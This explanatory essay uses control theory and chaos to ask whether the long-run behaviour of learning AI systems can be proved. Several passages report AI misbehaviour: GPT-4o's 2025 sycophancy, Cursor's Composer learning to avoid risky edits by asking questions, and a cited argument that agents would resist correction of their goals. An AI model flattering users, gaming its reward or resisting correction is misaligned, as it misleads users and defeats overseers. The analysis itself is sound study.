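# Can the long-run behaviour of learning AI systems be guaranteed? Stability proofs, chaos and weaker targets

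## What does it mean to guarantee a learning system's long-run behaviour?

A long-run guarantee for an AI system is a proof, under stated assumptions, of how the system will behave over a very long or unlimited time. The idea comes from control engineering and from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies anything that changes step by step according to a rule. For example, suppose developers update an assistant every week, and one week a faulty batch of user ratings rewards flattery, so the assistant starts agreeing with people who are wrong. The developers don't notice and keep updating it as before. Over the following weeks, the assistant may return to its earlier behaviour, settle into flattery for good, or keep drifting a little each week without settling. A guarantee would be a proof, made beforehand, of which of these will happen.

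Something close to this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the model GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's automated tests looked good and trial users liked the new version. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday night staff were changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The behaviour recovered only because staff stepped in, so whether the system counts as stable depends on whether they are considered part of it.

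People have argued over stability proofs for self-improving AI since at least 2002, when the debate already covered chaos and the slow drift of goals.

### States, attractors and basins

The *state* of a system is everything that determines what it does next. For a marble in a bowl, the state is its position and speed. For the assistant, it is the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), any stored memory, and the surroundings, including users. An *update rule* F turns one state into the next, x(t+1) = F(x(t)). The rule is gravity and friction for the marble and the weekly training run for the assistant. A *disturbance* is an influence that the design did not intend, such as a knock on the table or a batch of bad ratings.

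A real assistant's state has billions of coordinates, but one number is enough to show the remaining ideas. Let x be the share of cases in which the assistant corrects a mistaken user instead of agreeing. Suppose each week the developers sample three answers to every question and retrain the assistant on whichever kind is in the majority. The probability that at least two of the three are corrections is 3x²(1 − x) + x³. If all questions are alike and the training works perfectly, each week changes x according to the map x → x²(3 − 2x). The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) use the same map, but don't apply it to an assistant.

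An *attractor* is a set of states that nearby states approach and then do not leave. The bottom of the bowl is one, and the toy assistant has two, at x = 0 and x = 1. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor contains all the starting states that end up there. The marble's basin is everywhere inside the rim, and the basin of x = 1 is every share above one half. If a bad update lowers the assistant's share from 1 to 0.6, the weekly vote raises it back towards 1, through 0.648, 0.716 and 0.803. If the update lowers it to 0.4, the vote takes it down towards 0 instead, and the change in behaviour is permanent.

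*Asymptotic stability* asks for two things at once: small disturbances stay small, and they eventually die out. A marble has it in a bowl with friction. Without friction it would roll back and forth for ever, never far off and never at rest. The toy assistant has it at x = 1, where an error of 0.1 shrinks in two weeks to 0.002. (The usual proof exhibits a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path.)

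A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other, and *Attraction and Repulsion* gives an example of each case. On a circle of circumference 1, the rule τ → τ + sin²(πτ)/10 eventually brings every point to 0. But a point that starts 10⁻¹⁰ past 0 first travels the whole way round the circle. It takes roughly ten billion steps to move noticeably, so in any shorter test it would appear to be at rest. The other map, x → x(1 − sin²(π/x)), has resting points at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which get ever closer to 0. A state pushed from 0 to 1/1000 stays at 1/1000. The error remains small but is never corrected, and many such pushes can add up to drift.

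An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The inside of the bowl is one for a slow marble, and the shares from one half to 1 are one for the assistant. A *trapping region* is a more robust kind of invariant set, a closed and bounded set that the update maps strictly into its own interior. This leaves a margin at the edge, so the region still traps if the true update rule differs slightly from the one on paper, as it surely will for an AI system. However, the behaviour inside the region can change completely. The map x → 2x² − x³ has a resting point at 1 and a trapping region from −1/2 to 2. If the map is multiplied by 0.9, the region still traps, but there is no longer a resting point at 1 and every path in the region converges to 0.

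### The four parts of a guarantee

In these terms, a guarantee has a standard form: *for all starting states in A and all disturbances in D, property P holds for time T*. In the strongest version, A includes every state, D includes every disturbance, P is full recovery and T is infinite. No learning system meets it, because a large enough disturbance can overwrite the whole system. Real guarantees weaken at least one of the four, and the toy assistant shows how strengthening one can require weakening another.

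If the system starts at x = 1, it recovers from a single bad week that lowers the share by 0.3. If D includes a push every week, the system cannot withstand pushes larger than about 0.096 indefinitely, because that is the most the vote ever adds to the share in one week. With weekly pushes of up to 0.09, the share may never return to 1, so P has to be weakened from recovery to *ultimate boundedness*, which means that the system ends up within a known distance of the target (here about 0.16) and stays there. A also shrinks, from all shares above 0.5 to those above roughly 0.73, because just below 0.73 the vote restores less than the pushes can take away.

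If the weekly push rises to 0.10, T is the only part of the guarantee left to weaken. The share stays above one half for 34 weeks, then drops below it in the 35th and continues toward the other end of its range. A guarantee that the share stays above one half for 30 weeks would therefore be true. Between weeks 10 and 20 the share falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, so most observers would think the system had settled.

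Safety evaluations before a release loosely fit the same form, although they sample behaviour and prove nothing. A is a single state, the model as tested; D is whatever inputs the testers try; T runs until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that T shrinks towards nothing if a model learns while it serves users. It suggests, as one remedy, a "drift bound", a rule that a deployed model must stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and be evaluated again if it exceeds that distance. P would then be an invariance property. According to the essay, nobody has worked out such bounds.

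### What changes an AI system

How long T lasts in practice depends on the process changing the system. Training changes the weights θ in many small steps, in the simplest case θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures error on the training data and η sets the step size. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes training from text generation, where the weights stay fixed and the state is the text so far, which grows by one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. A theorem about one of these systems does not apply to the other.

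After training, most deployed models undergo *operation with memory*. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, written early in 2026, reports that developers usually freeze a frontier model's weights at deployment and keep what the assistant seems to remember about a user in a separate database. Some agents also revise their own written instructions, which Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists as one route to lasting change. The system's state can therefore change while its weights stay fixed. An operator can fix some problems in that state by deleting a bad document, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

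*Retraining on new data* changes the weights between versions. According to Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, most providers release a named model every few months, while Cursor retrains its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releases new versions throughout the day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar cycle for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. At that rate, Composer is updated more than thirty times as often as the weekly assistant in the opening, but it still changes in discrete versions, each checked before release. According to the Oxford essay, learning without such breaks had not reached frontier models at scale by January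 2026. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (July 2026) treats it as an open question whether a model can accumulate facts that way at all.

*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code, weights, learning rule or goals, or designs its successor. So far, systems have changed their own weights only in laboratory experiments. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave open models of four sizes access to their own weights, a set of graded answers to mathematics practice problems, and a programming session with all training tools switched off. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, wrote an edit that raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The 9-billion-weight model ran 18 tests of its edits and still submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, so the disturbance came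 from the system itself.

Fan and colleagues report that the large model in use only improved over eight sessions. But every session began from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) observes. The experiment never let an edited model edit itself again, so it doesn't show how the model would behave in the long run. The newspaper also found no independent replication.

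### Chaos

*Chaos* is bounded, deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The standard example is the map x → 4x(1 − x), one of a family that, as Farid recounts, began as a model of insect populations. If x is between 0 and 1, so is the result, which reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1/2. The interval is therefore an invariant set, but prediction inside it fails quickly. Substituting x = sin²(πθ) and applying the double-angle formula turns the rule into θ → 2θ, so each step doubles any error in θ.

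The error in x doubles too, on average. The *Lyapunov exponent*, which is the average exponential rate at which nearby paths separate, is ln 2 per step for almost every start. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ thus reaches order one after about ln(10¹⁰)/ln 2 ≈ 33 steps, at which point the forecast is worthless. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely buys ten more steps. (Growing errors alone are not enough for chaos. The map x → 2x has the same exponent, but its paths run off to infinity.)

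How long a guarantee holds depends on the property P. For example, x stays between 0 and 1 for all time, but it typically stays within 0.01 of the forecast for only about 26 steps.

### Stable does not mean good

An attractor isn't desirable by definition. *Attraction and Repulsion* mentions in a footnote that a group of evolutionary biologists disliked the word because they thought it implied a purpose, and explains that it "simply describes where typical orbits actually go".

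In the toy assistant, for example, let y = 1 − x be the share of flattering answers. The weekly rule for y is y → y²(3 − 2y), the same formula as before, so every theorem about the return to honesty also holds for the return to flattery. If the assistant has settled at flattery, a corrective update that lifts the share of honest answers to 0.4 wears off within about six weeks.

Goals may behave the same way. *The alignment stability problem*, a post about future systems that keep learning after deployment, argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent pursuing its goals will try to keep those goals from changing. That would be welcome if the goals were good, but if they were harmful, the system's stability would defeat its overseers' attempts to correct them, because a correction is also a disturbance. The argument is about hypothetical agents, and the post offers no experiments to support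 it. The post also expects continued learning to change how a system interprets its goals.

A mild version has already appeared in a commercial product, Cursor's Composer. The model's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it incurred no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. This incentive never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. They caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function. OpenAI's rollback about a year earlier reset the system's state, whereas a new reward changes the update rule and therefore where the system is heading. If Cursor had only restored an older checkpoint and kept training with the old reward, the rate of edits would presumably have started falling again.

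## How is recovery from a disturbance proved?

A system can start from infinitely many states, so nobody can prove recovery by computing paths one at a time. The standard method, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and keeps falling everywhere else. If such a function exists, the system has to end up at the target.

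The toy assistant has a simple Lyapunov function. Its share x of honest corrections follows x → x²(3 − 2x) each week, and V = 1 − x measures its distance from full honesty. V changes by −x(1 − x)(2x − 1) each week, which is negative for every share between one half and 1. V therefore keeps falling, and it can't settle above zero because no share in that range leaves it unchanged. This proves that the assistant approaches full honesty from any starting share above one half. Between 0 and one half V rises, so the proof covers the whole basin of attraction.

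### Lyapunov functions

In the general method, the designer guesses a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, uses the update rule to work out how V changes in one step, and checks the sign of that change over all states of interest. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weaker result from a stronger one. If V never rises, a system that starts near the target stays near it. If V strictly falls everywhere away from the target, the system also converges to the target. For the proof to cover starting points arbitrarily far from the target, V must grow without limit in every direction. Otherwise, the state could move off to infinity while V kept falling.

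The designer has to find V and know the update rule well enough to be sure of that sign. For linear systems, V can be a quadratic function, and the check becomes a matrix inequality that a computer can test. Solving an optimal control problem can also produce V. If the designer assigns a quadratic cost to deviation and effort, and picks the control policy with the lowest total future cost, that remaining total is a Lyapunov function, because each step reduces it by exactly the cost of that step. Outside such cases there is no general method, although computers can now search for candidates. Vernade and colleagues count thousands of adaptive control papers over three decades that were largely about constructing these functions.

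### A controller that never learns its system

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that deals with controllers that adjust themselves while running, which makes it the closest thing to an established theory of stable learning. A small example is enough to follow its successes and failures. Let x be the amount by which a chemical reactor is too hot. The reaction speeds up with heat, so a deviation feeds itself at an unknown rate a, and the operator can add heating or cooling u:

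x' = ax + u,

where the prime means the rate of change over time. The controller cools in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx, and the factor k is its *gain*. If k is larger than a, the deviation dies out. Since nobody knows a, the controller raises the gain for as long as there is any deviation:

k' = γx².

The constant γ sets the speed of learning. The state now has two parts, the deviation x and the learned parameter k, which corresponds to the weights in an AI system.

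The obvious candidate for V is x²/2. It changes at the rate −(k − a)x², which is negative only once k has passed a, and nobody can tell when that happens. The remedy is to add a term for the gain. Take any number k* greater than a and let

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

The added term changes at the rate (k − k*)k'/γ = (k − k*)x². In the sum, k cancels:

V' = −(k − a)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x².

This is never positive, whatever a is. V contains an unknown number, but this doesn't matter because V appears only in the proof, and the update rule contains neither a nor k*. Designers work backwards, choosing the update rule so that the terms cancel.

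The last step is to show that the deviation x goes to zero. V never rises, so x and k stay bounded. V also falls at a rate of (k* − a)x² and can't fall by more than its starting value, so the integral of x² over all time is finite. Because x can't change arbitrarily fast, this rules out an endless series of ever briefer spikes, and x must go to zero.

For example, let a = γ = 1 and start from x = 1 and k = 0. With k* = 2, V begins at 2.5, so the total of x² over time is at most 2.5; the true figure is 2.41. The deviation grows to 1.41 while the gain is too low, then shrinks to zero as the gain levels off at 2.41. Starting from x = 10 instead, the gain would level off at about 11. The reactor recovers in both cases, but the final gain differs even though a is 1 in both, so the final gain shows only that a is below it.

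Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, analyse nearly the same controller and complain that researchers in their field often describe such results as global asymptotic stability. The proof covers only x. If a fault moves the gain from 2.4 to 3, the gain stays at 3, so the disturbance permanently changes what the system learned. A fault that resets the gain to zero is worse, because the reactor is then unstable until the gain recovers. During that time x climbs to a peak of 1, which it reaches after 7.6 units of time if it was 0.001 at the reset and after 14.5 if it was a millionth. A smaller initial deviation only delays the peak, so no single deadline for recovery holds for all starting points, even within a bounded region, as Karafyllis and Krstic prove for their version.

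### Contraction

A *contraction* is an update F that shrinks the distance between any two states to at most q times what it was, where q is a fixed number below 1. After n steps, the distance between two copies of the system is at most qⁿ times their initial distance, so the effect of the starting point fades.

Convergence follows from comparing a path with itself one step later. Each move is at most q times as long as the one before it, with q less than 1, so the moves add up to a finite distance and the path settles at a resting point. There can be only one resting point, because a step brings any two states closer together but would leave two resting points where they are. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which is useful for learning systems because the designer doesn't have to know where the resting point is. The theorem requires each step to reduce the distance between every pair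 of states in the region to at most q times what it was, using the same suitable measure of distance throughout.

Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) provides a standard example. To evaluate a fixed policy, an algorithm estimates the long-run reward of each action and repeatedly corrects its estimates against each other. Vernade and colleagues note that this correction is a contraction. The factor q is the discount applied to future rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the error falls by a factor of 100 in about 460 rounds of correction, whatever the starting estimates, provided each round is computed exactly.

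Contraction is harder to obtain than a Lyapunov function. The toy assistant's update multiplies small differences by 6x(1 − x), which, for shares above one half, is below 1 only when the share is above about 0.79. Between 0.8 and 1 the update is a contraction with factor 0.96, whereas the Lyapunov function V = 1 − x proved recovery from any share above one half. On the full range from 0 to 1, the update is not a contraction under any measure of distance, because the assistant has more than one resting point. The adaptive controller is not a contraction for the same reason. It is at rest both at x = 0, k = 2 and at x = 0, k = 3, and those two states never get closer together.

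### Disturbances that don't stop

So far the disturbance has been a single push. If a contraction with factor q receives a push of up to δ at every step, its distance e from the resting point obeys e(t+1) ≤ q·e(t) + δ, and repeated substitution gives an eventual distance of at most δ/(1 − q). With q = 0.99, that distance can be a hundred times the size of one push.

*Input-to-state stability*, which the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced, turns this kind of bound into a definition. A system has the property if, for every start and every disturbance that never exceeds D in size,

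|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + g(D).

Here x is the whole state. The function β describes how the effect of the starting state fades to zero over time. The function g gives the size of the lasting deviation for a disturbance of a given size, and g(0) = 0. If the disturbance stops, the deviation eventually disappears too.

A reactor with a fixed gain k above a satisfies this. With an outside heat source d, where |d| is at most D, the equation becomes x' = −(k − a)x + d, and the deviation is at most e^(−(k−a)t)|x(0)| + D/(k − a). For k − a = 2 and D = 1, this bound approaches 0.5 over time. To calculate the bound, the designer needs upper limits on |d| and a.

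The adaptive controller was supposed to make knowledge of a unnecessary, but it does not have the property. With a constant disturbance d, the rate of change of V becomes −(k* − a)x² + xd. When x is small, the second term can outweigh the first, V can rise, and nothing in the proof limits k any longer. The gain does in fact grow for ever. Once it is large, x sits close to the value at which cooling balances the heat source, d/(k − a). The gain therefore grows at the rate γd²/(k − a)², and integrating gives roughly

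k − a = (3γd²t)^(1/3).

With a = γ = d = 1, this is about 30 at t = 9,000 and about 300 at t = 9,000,000. Meanwhile x shrinks, reaching about 0.03 at t = 9,000. Someone who monitored only the temperature would think the controller was steadily improving.

Karafyllis and Krstic show the same growth in a simulation where the disturbance is a sine wave. Their proof of boundedness for the unmodified controller covers only disturbances whose total energy is finite, which excludes any constant nonzero disturbance.

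### Why a high gain is dangerous

In the equation x' = ax + u, a higher gain is never harmful. Real equipment has faster processes that the equation omits, such as a sensor responding or a valve opening. Suppose the cooling responds to a temperature reading that is 0.05 time units old. At a low gain, this delay hardly matters. Above a gain of about 30.8, each correction is so strong and arrives so late that it overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, and the swings grow.

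In the example with d = 1, the gain reaches that level at about t = 8,800, after a very long period of apparent improvement. The swings then make x² larger, which raises the gain faster, and the update rule cannot lower it. The Lyapunov proof is correct, but it applies to a reactor without the delay.

Updating in steps causes a similar problem. If the reactor moves in steps of 0.05, so that x becomes x − 0.05(k − a)x, any deviation changes sign and grows at each step once k − a exceeds 40. Gradient descent diverges in the same way when its step size is too large. Vernade and colleagues point out that the cancellation in V leaves extra terms when time is discrete, and that rigorous proofs then typically require slow adaptation or further changes to the update rule.

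### Leakage and other repairs

The most popular repair makes the gain leak away at a constant rate:

k' = γx² − σk.

This changes the rate of V as well. Let s be the smaller of σ and k* − a. A few lines of algebra give

V' ≤ −sV + σk*²/(2γ) + d²/(2(k* − a)).

When V is large, the first term dominates and V falls, so both x and k stay bounded under any bounded disturbance. With σ = 0.1 and the earlier numbers, a constant disturbance of 1 now leaves the gain at 2.9 instead of driving it up without limit.

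The cost appears when there is no disturbance at all. If x stays near zero, the gain leaks away until it is below a. The reactor is then unstable again, x grows, and the growth rebuilds the gain. These swings die down to a state in which learning exactly replaces leakage. That requires k = a and γx² = σa, so x settles at ±√(σa/γ), or about ±0.32. The original controller returned to zero when undisturbed and broke down under a persistent push. The leaky one withstands the push and never quite returns to zero. (The inequality is pessimistic, as Lyapunov bounds often are: with the best choice of k*, it guarantees only that an undisturbed x ends up within 1.1 of zero.)

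Reducing the leak to σ = 0.001 lowers the resting error to 0.03, but the gain then rises to almost 11 under a disturbance of 1. Karafyllis and Krstic's main objection is that the size of the resting error depends on the unknown number a, so the designer can prove that a bound exists but cannot calculate it in advance.

Two other common repairs are a *dead zone*, which switches learning off while the deviation is small, and *projection*, which caps the gain at a fixed value. The table shows where the reactor ends up under each rule, starting from x = 1 and k = 0 with a = γ = 1.

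| Rule for the gain | No disturbance | Constant disturbance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| k' = x² | x = 0, k = 2.4 | x = 0.03, k = 31 at t = 9,000 and rising |
| Leakage, σ = 0.1 | x = ±0.32, k = 1 | x = 0.54, k = 2.9 |
| Dead zone, no learning within 0.1 of zero | x = 0, k = 2.4 | x = 0.1, k = 11 |
| Projection, k at most 20 | x = 0, k = 2.4 | x = 0.05, k = 20 |

Leakage has the worst numbers of the three repairs, but the other two depend on information that it doesn't use. A ceiling of 20 works only if a is below 20 and the hidden delay allows a gain of 20. The dead zone keeps the gain safe only if the disturbance is small enough. At d = 4 the gain would climb to 41, well past the limit set by the delay. Karafyllis and Krstic combine a dead zone with learning that slows as the gain rises and with extra damping for large deviations. In their model, the designer can then set the eventual size of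 x in advance, however large the disturbance is.

### The proofs meet real machines

Engineers learned about these weaknesses in roughly the same order as in the example. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces adaptive control to autopilots of the 1950s. An early update method, the "MIT rule", used plain gradient descent on the tracking error and could become unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. In 1967 an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed while flying with a controller that tuned its gains by heuristics (*Regret Analysis*, 2025). During the 1960s researchers began deriving update rules from Lyapunov functions instead, and by the end of the 1970s they had proved global stability for several families of adaptive controllers.

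Charles Rohrs and three colleagues at MIT then examined the assumptions behind those proofs. All the proofs required the designer to know a structural fact about the controlled system, roughly how many stages of lag separate an input from its effect. In the standard designs, this means assuming that the response lags by no more than a quarter of a cycle at any frequency. No physical machine satisfies that, because every machine has extra lag at high enough frequencies that the model leaves out. Every machine also picks up some persistent disturbance, such as 60-hertz mains hum.

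In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) traced the weakness to the learning rule. Each algorithm they studied multiplies the error by another signal, adds up the product over time, and multiplies the total by a signal again. The rule k' = γx² with u = −kx has the same form. If the error and the other signal contain a wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average, so its running total grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this part of the loop can amplify a signal by an unlimited factor.

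They described two ways in which the amplification could make a machine unstable. A command might contain a wave at exactly the frequency where the hidden lag turns correction into reinforcement. A persistent disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, might also push the gain up until it excited the hidden dynamics, as in the reactor. They acknowledged that the step from unlimited amplification to instability was heuristic, and supported it with simulations.

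Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The journal version (1985) limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published and to systems with unmodelled dynamics. It also discusses a remedy that other researchers had since proposed, which was to give the system commands varied enough to identify its parameters. With such commands, the idealised system recovers exponentially fast and so tolerates some modelling error, though possibly very little. The commands must also vary mainly at low frequencies, because those that caused instability in the paper were already varied enough by the usual measure.

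The other line of repair was to change the learning rule, by leakage, dead zones or projection. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare these changes to regularisation in machine learning, and the term −σk has the same form as weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. But the repairs took a long time to yield guarantees as broad as the ones that Rohrs and colleagues had undermined. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) write in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that most of the answers from the 1980s and 1990s were qualitative or held only near a particular operating state. Their theorem shows that projection keeps the whole system bounded from any start and for any command. It covers systems with a single controlled variable and a certain class of hidden dynamics, including the original counterexample. Boundedness is a weaker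 guarantee than the one in the proofs of the 1970s, which was that the error would vanish.

### Chaotic gains

Hidden dynamics don't always cause a breakdown. Mareels and Bitmead (1986), in *Nonlinear dynamics in adaptive control*, studied an adaptive controller that updates in discrete steps. They reduced the whole system to one nonlinear equation, in which a parameter b represents the size and sign of the dynamics missing from the model. The gain ends up repeating a cycle when b is negative and is chaotic when b is positive, but over a range of values of b the chaotic gain still stabilises the system it controls.

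If each step multiplies the deviation by some factor, the deviation dies out whenever the geometric mean of the factors is below 1. Suppose a chaotic learned gain makes the factor jump irregularly between 1.5 and 0.2, each half of the time. The deviation grows on about half the steps, but over a long run it shrinks by an average of 45% per step, while the gain never settles and soon becomes unpredictable. It can therefore be possible to prove that the controlled quantity recovers even when it is impossible to prove that the learned parameter settles.

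*New aspects of dynamics of adaptive control systems with a reference model* (Krutova, 1986) reported a strange attractor, the intricate kind that usually accompanies chaos, in a different type of adaptive controller. The attractor appeared when the real control loop did not match the model it was meant to imitate and the noise was not random.

### Learning systems today

Modern reinforcement learning mostly lacks such proofs. Vernade and colleagues describe two research cultures, one that expects a certificate of stability and one that expects good benchmark scores. Widely used algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which trains one neural network to act and another to judge the actions, have no guarantee of convergence. The standard update for the judging network can diverge. The contraction argument doesn't rule this out, because it relies on exact corrections to a complete table of estimates.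 The tutorial also notes that in adaptive control, leakage and projection may leave errors that depend on unknown quantities.

Vernade and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches on a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic, froze it, and after 200,000 steps of use halved the damping in all six joints. The frozen policy's performance collapsed. When a classical adaptive controller adjusted the joints underneath the policy, the robot ran well again.

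The proof does not apply to the robot, however, because the robot's contact with the ground is too irregular for the linear model that the theory requires. The researchers instead measured the error one step ahead rather than over the whole path, which gives up the theoretical guarantee. They also had to cut the learning speed to 10⁻⁷ to prevent instability, and restrict a gain to a narrow range. The evidence that this controller recovers is therefore experimental, and comes from one kind of change in one simulated robot.

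Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply Lyapunov's method directly to a learning model in *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift*. Their model is a classifier that reads text and images while the data gradually change, as when new slang or new kinds of fake picture appear. A controller raises the learning rate when errors increase and gives more weight to whichever input has become more reliable. They define V as half the squared prediction error and claim that the error stays within a bound while the data change at a limited rate, and goes to zero if the change stops.

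The result depends on three axioms. The first limits how fast the data can drift. The second requires that the model can fit the data however they change, which resembles the older assumption that an ideal gain exists. The third requires that small changes in the error and the parameters have proportionally bounded effects at the next step. Pan and colleagues say that this helps by "preventing chaotic or overly sensitive responses", but a bound on one step does not rule out chaos. The map x → 4x(1 − x) is chaotic even though it never enlarges a small difference by more than a factor of four per step. Measurements are needed to determine whether training a real network amplifies small differences over many steps.

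## Is the training of neural networks chaotic?

Gradient descent can be chaotic even when it trains a single weight, if the steps are large enough. For larger networks, the evidence is mixed. A tiny change at the start of training reliably leads to a different network, but the same change made a little later has much less effect. Only some experiments have found the exponential growth of small differences that defines chaos.

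### A chaotic learning rule with one weight

Let q be the only weight and (q² − 1)²/4 the loss. The loss has two valleys, with minima at q = 1 and q = −1. Its slope is q³ − q, so gradient descent with step size η follows the rule

q → q − η(q³ − q).

The curvature λ (the second derivative of the loss) is 2 at either minimum. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the weight's signed distance from it by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. When ηλ is above 2, the weight lands farther away, and the minimum is no longer an attractor.

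The weight then settles into a cycle of two values, whose product is 1/η and whose squares sum to 1 + 1/η. At ηλ = 2.1, for example, it alternates between 1.09 and 0.87. Over one cycle, a small error is multiplied by 9 − 2(1 + η)². This factor passes −1 at η = √5 − 1, so the two-step cycle is stable only up to ηλ ≈ 2.47. In Farid's computations, a four-step cycle appears at 2.48 and an eight-step cycle near 2.58, and from about 2.62 there is no cycle of up to 64 steps. However, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) plotted the same system in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* and found windows of larger step sizes in which regular cycles return, with positive Lyapunov exponents between the windows.

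At η = 2, where ηλ = 4, the rule becomes q → 3q − 2q³, and a substitution like the earlier one for x → 4x(1 − x) proves that it is chaotic. Setting q = √2 sin θ turns the rule into θ → 3θ, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With any larger step size, almost every path diverges to infinity.

### The edge of stability

In this example the curvature at the minimum is always 2, so a larger step size brings the weight closer to chaos. With more weights, training may be able to reach flatter minima. Farid illustrates this with a model that has two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Its minima form a curved valley floor, and the curvature across the floor, w₁² + w₂², varies along it. With a step size of 0.95, a minimum is stable only if the curvature is below 2/0.95 ≈ 2.11. A run that starts where the curvature is 2.74 overshoots, and its loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66. But the swings also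 move the weights along the valley, and the weights settle at a stable minimum with a curvature of 2.01.

In larger networks, training also pushes the curvature up. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021, as Farid recounts, that the curvature in the steepest direction rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This regime is the *edge of stability*. Damian and colleagues explained it with two equations:

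q(t+1) = (1 − ηλ(t))·q(t)

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(α − g²q(t)²)

Here q is the deviation along the most curved direction, α is the rate at which training raises the curvature, and g measures how strongly the curvature varies. When λ exceeds 2/η, the swings in q grow. Larger swings raise the loss more where the curvature is high, so gradient descent drifts towards flatter regions and λ falls. Once λ is below 2/η, the swings shrink and the curvature starts to rise again. A network trained with a larger step size therefore tends to end up in a flatter region, with ηλ still near 2, instead of passing through the sequence of cycles into chaos.

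Farid tested this on a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. He trained it on all the data at once, using 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4 and three random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. In the 144 runs that didn't diverge, the final value of ηλ was between 2.00 and 2.42. None of these runs settled. At small step sizes the loss alternated between higher and lower values at every step, and at larger ones it fluctuated irregularly.

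In 26 of these runs he also measured how fast small differences grow. They grew by at most 1.9% every two steps, which he calls "neutral or weakly chaotic". Even at the highest rate, a difference would take about 1,700 steps to grow ten-million-fold.

### Two copies that differ in one weight

The most thorough experiment on sensitivity is in *The Butterfly Effect* by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025). They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, to sort photographs into ten categories. At a chosen moment they copied the network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end on the same images in the same order. They also removed the tiny random variations that computer hardware normally introduces. When they left the copy unchanged, the two networks finished identical, so any difference after a change was caused by it.

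The researchers compared the finished networks in four ways:

- **Distance** is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights.
- **Loss barrier** shows whether the networks ended up in the same valley of the loss. The researchers blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and checked how far the loss of the blend rose above the losses of the originals.
- **Barrier after reordering** allows for the fact that swapping neurons within a layer changes the weights but not what the network computes.
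- **Similarity of representations** compares the networks' internal responses to the same images.

A change at the start of training of just 0.01% of the network's initial scale produced a large barrier. So did changing a single weight by an amount well below ordinary hardware noise. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, and the internal responses differed too, so the networks had probably learned different functions. (A better reordering might still lower the barriers, though Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely.)

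The effect faded quickly. The same changes led to much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier.

A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in the step size each made training more stable, but combining them did not remove the sensitivity at the start. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear, because the main text says that larger batches of images improve stability and that weight decay reduces it, while the appendix says the opposite about both.

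Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern with a change of size 10⁻⁷. In VGG-16, a larger image classifier, the change led to a substantial barrier only if they made it within about the first 2,500 steps. The path of training also changes direction around that point, which they conjecture marks the end of a chaotic phase. They did not report a Lyapunov exponent, so their evidence shows early sensitivity but not how fast differences grow.

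### Pre-trained networks

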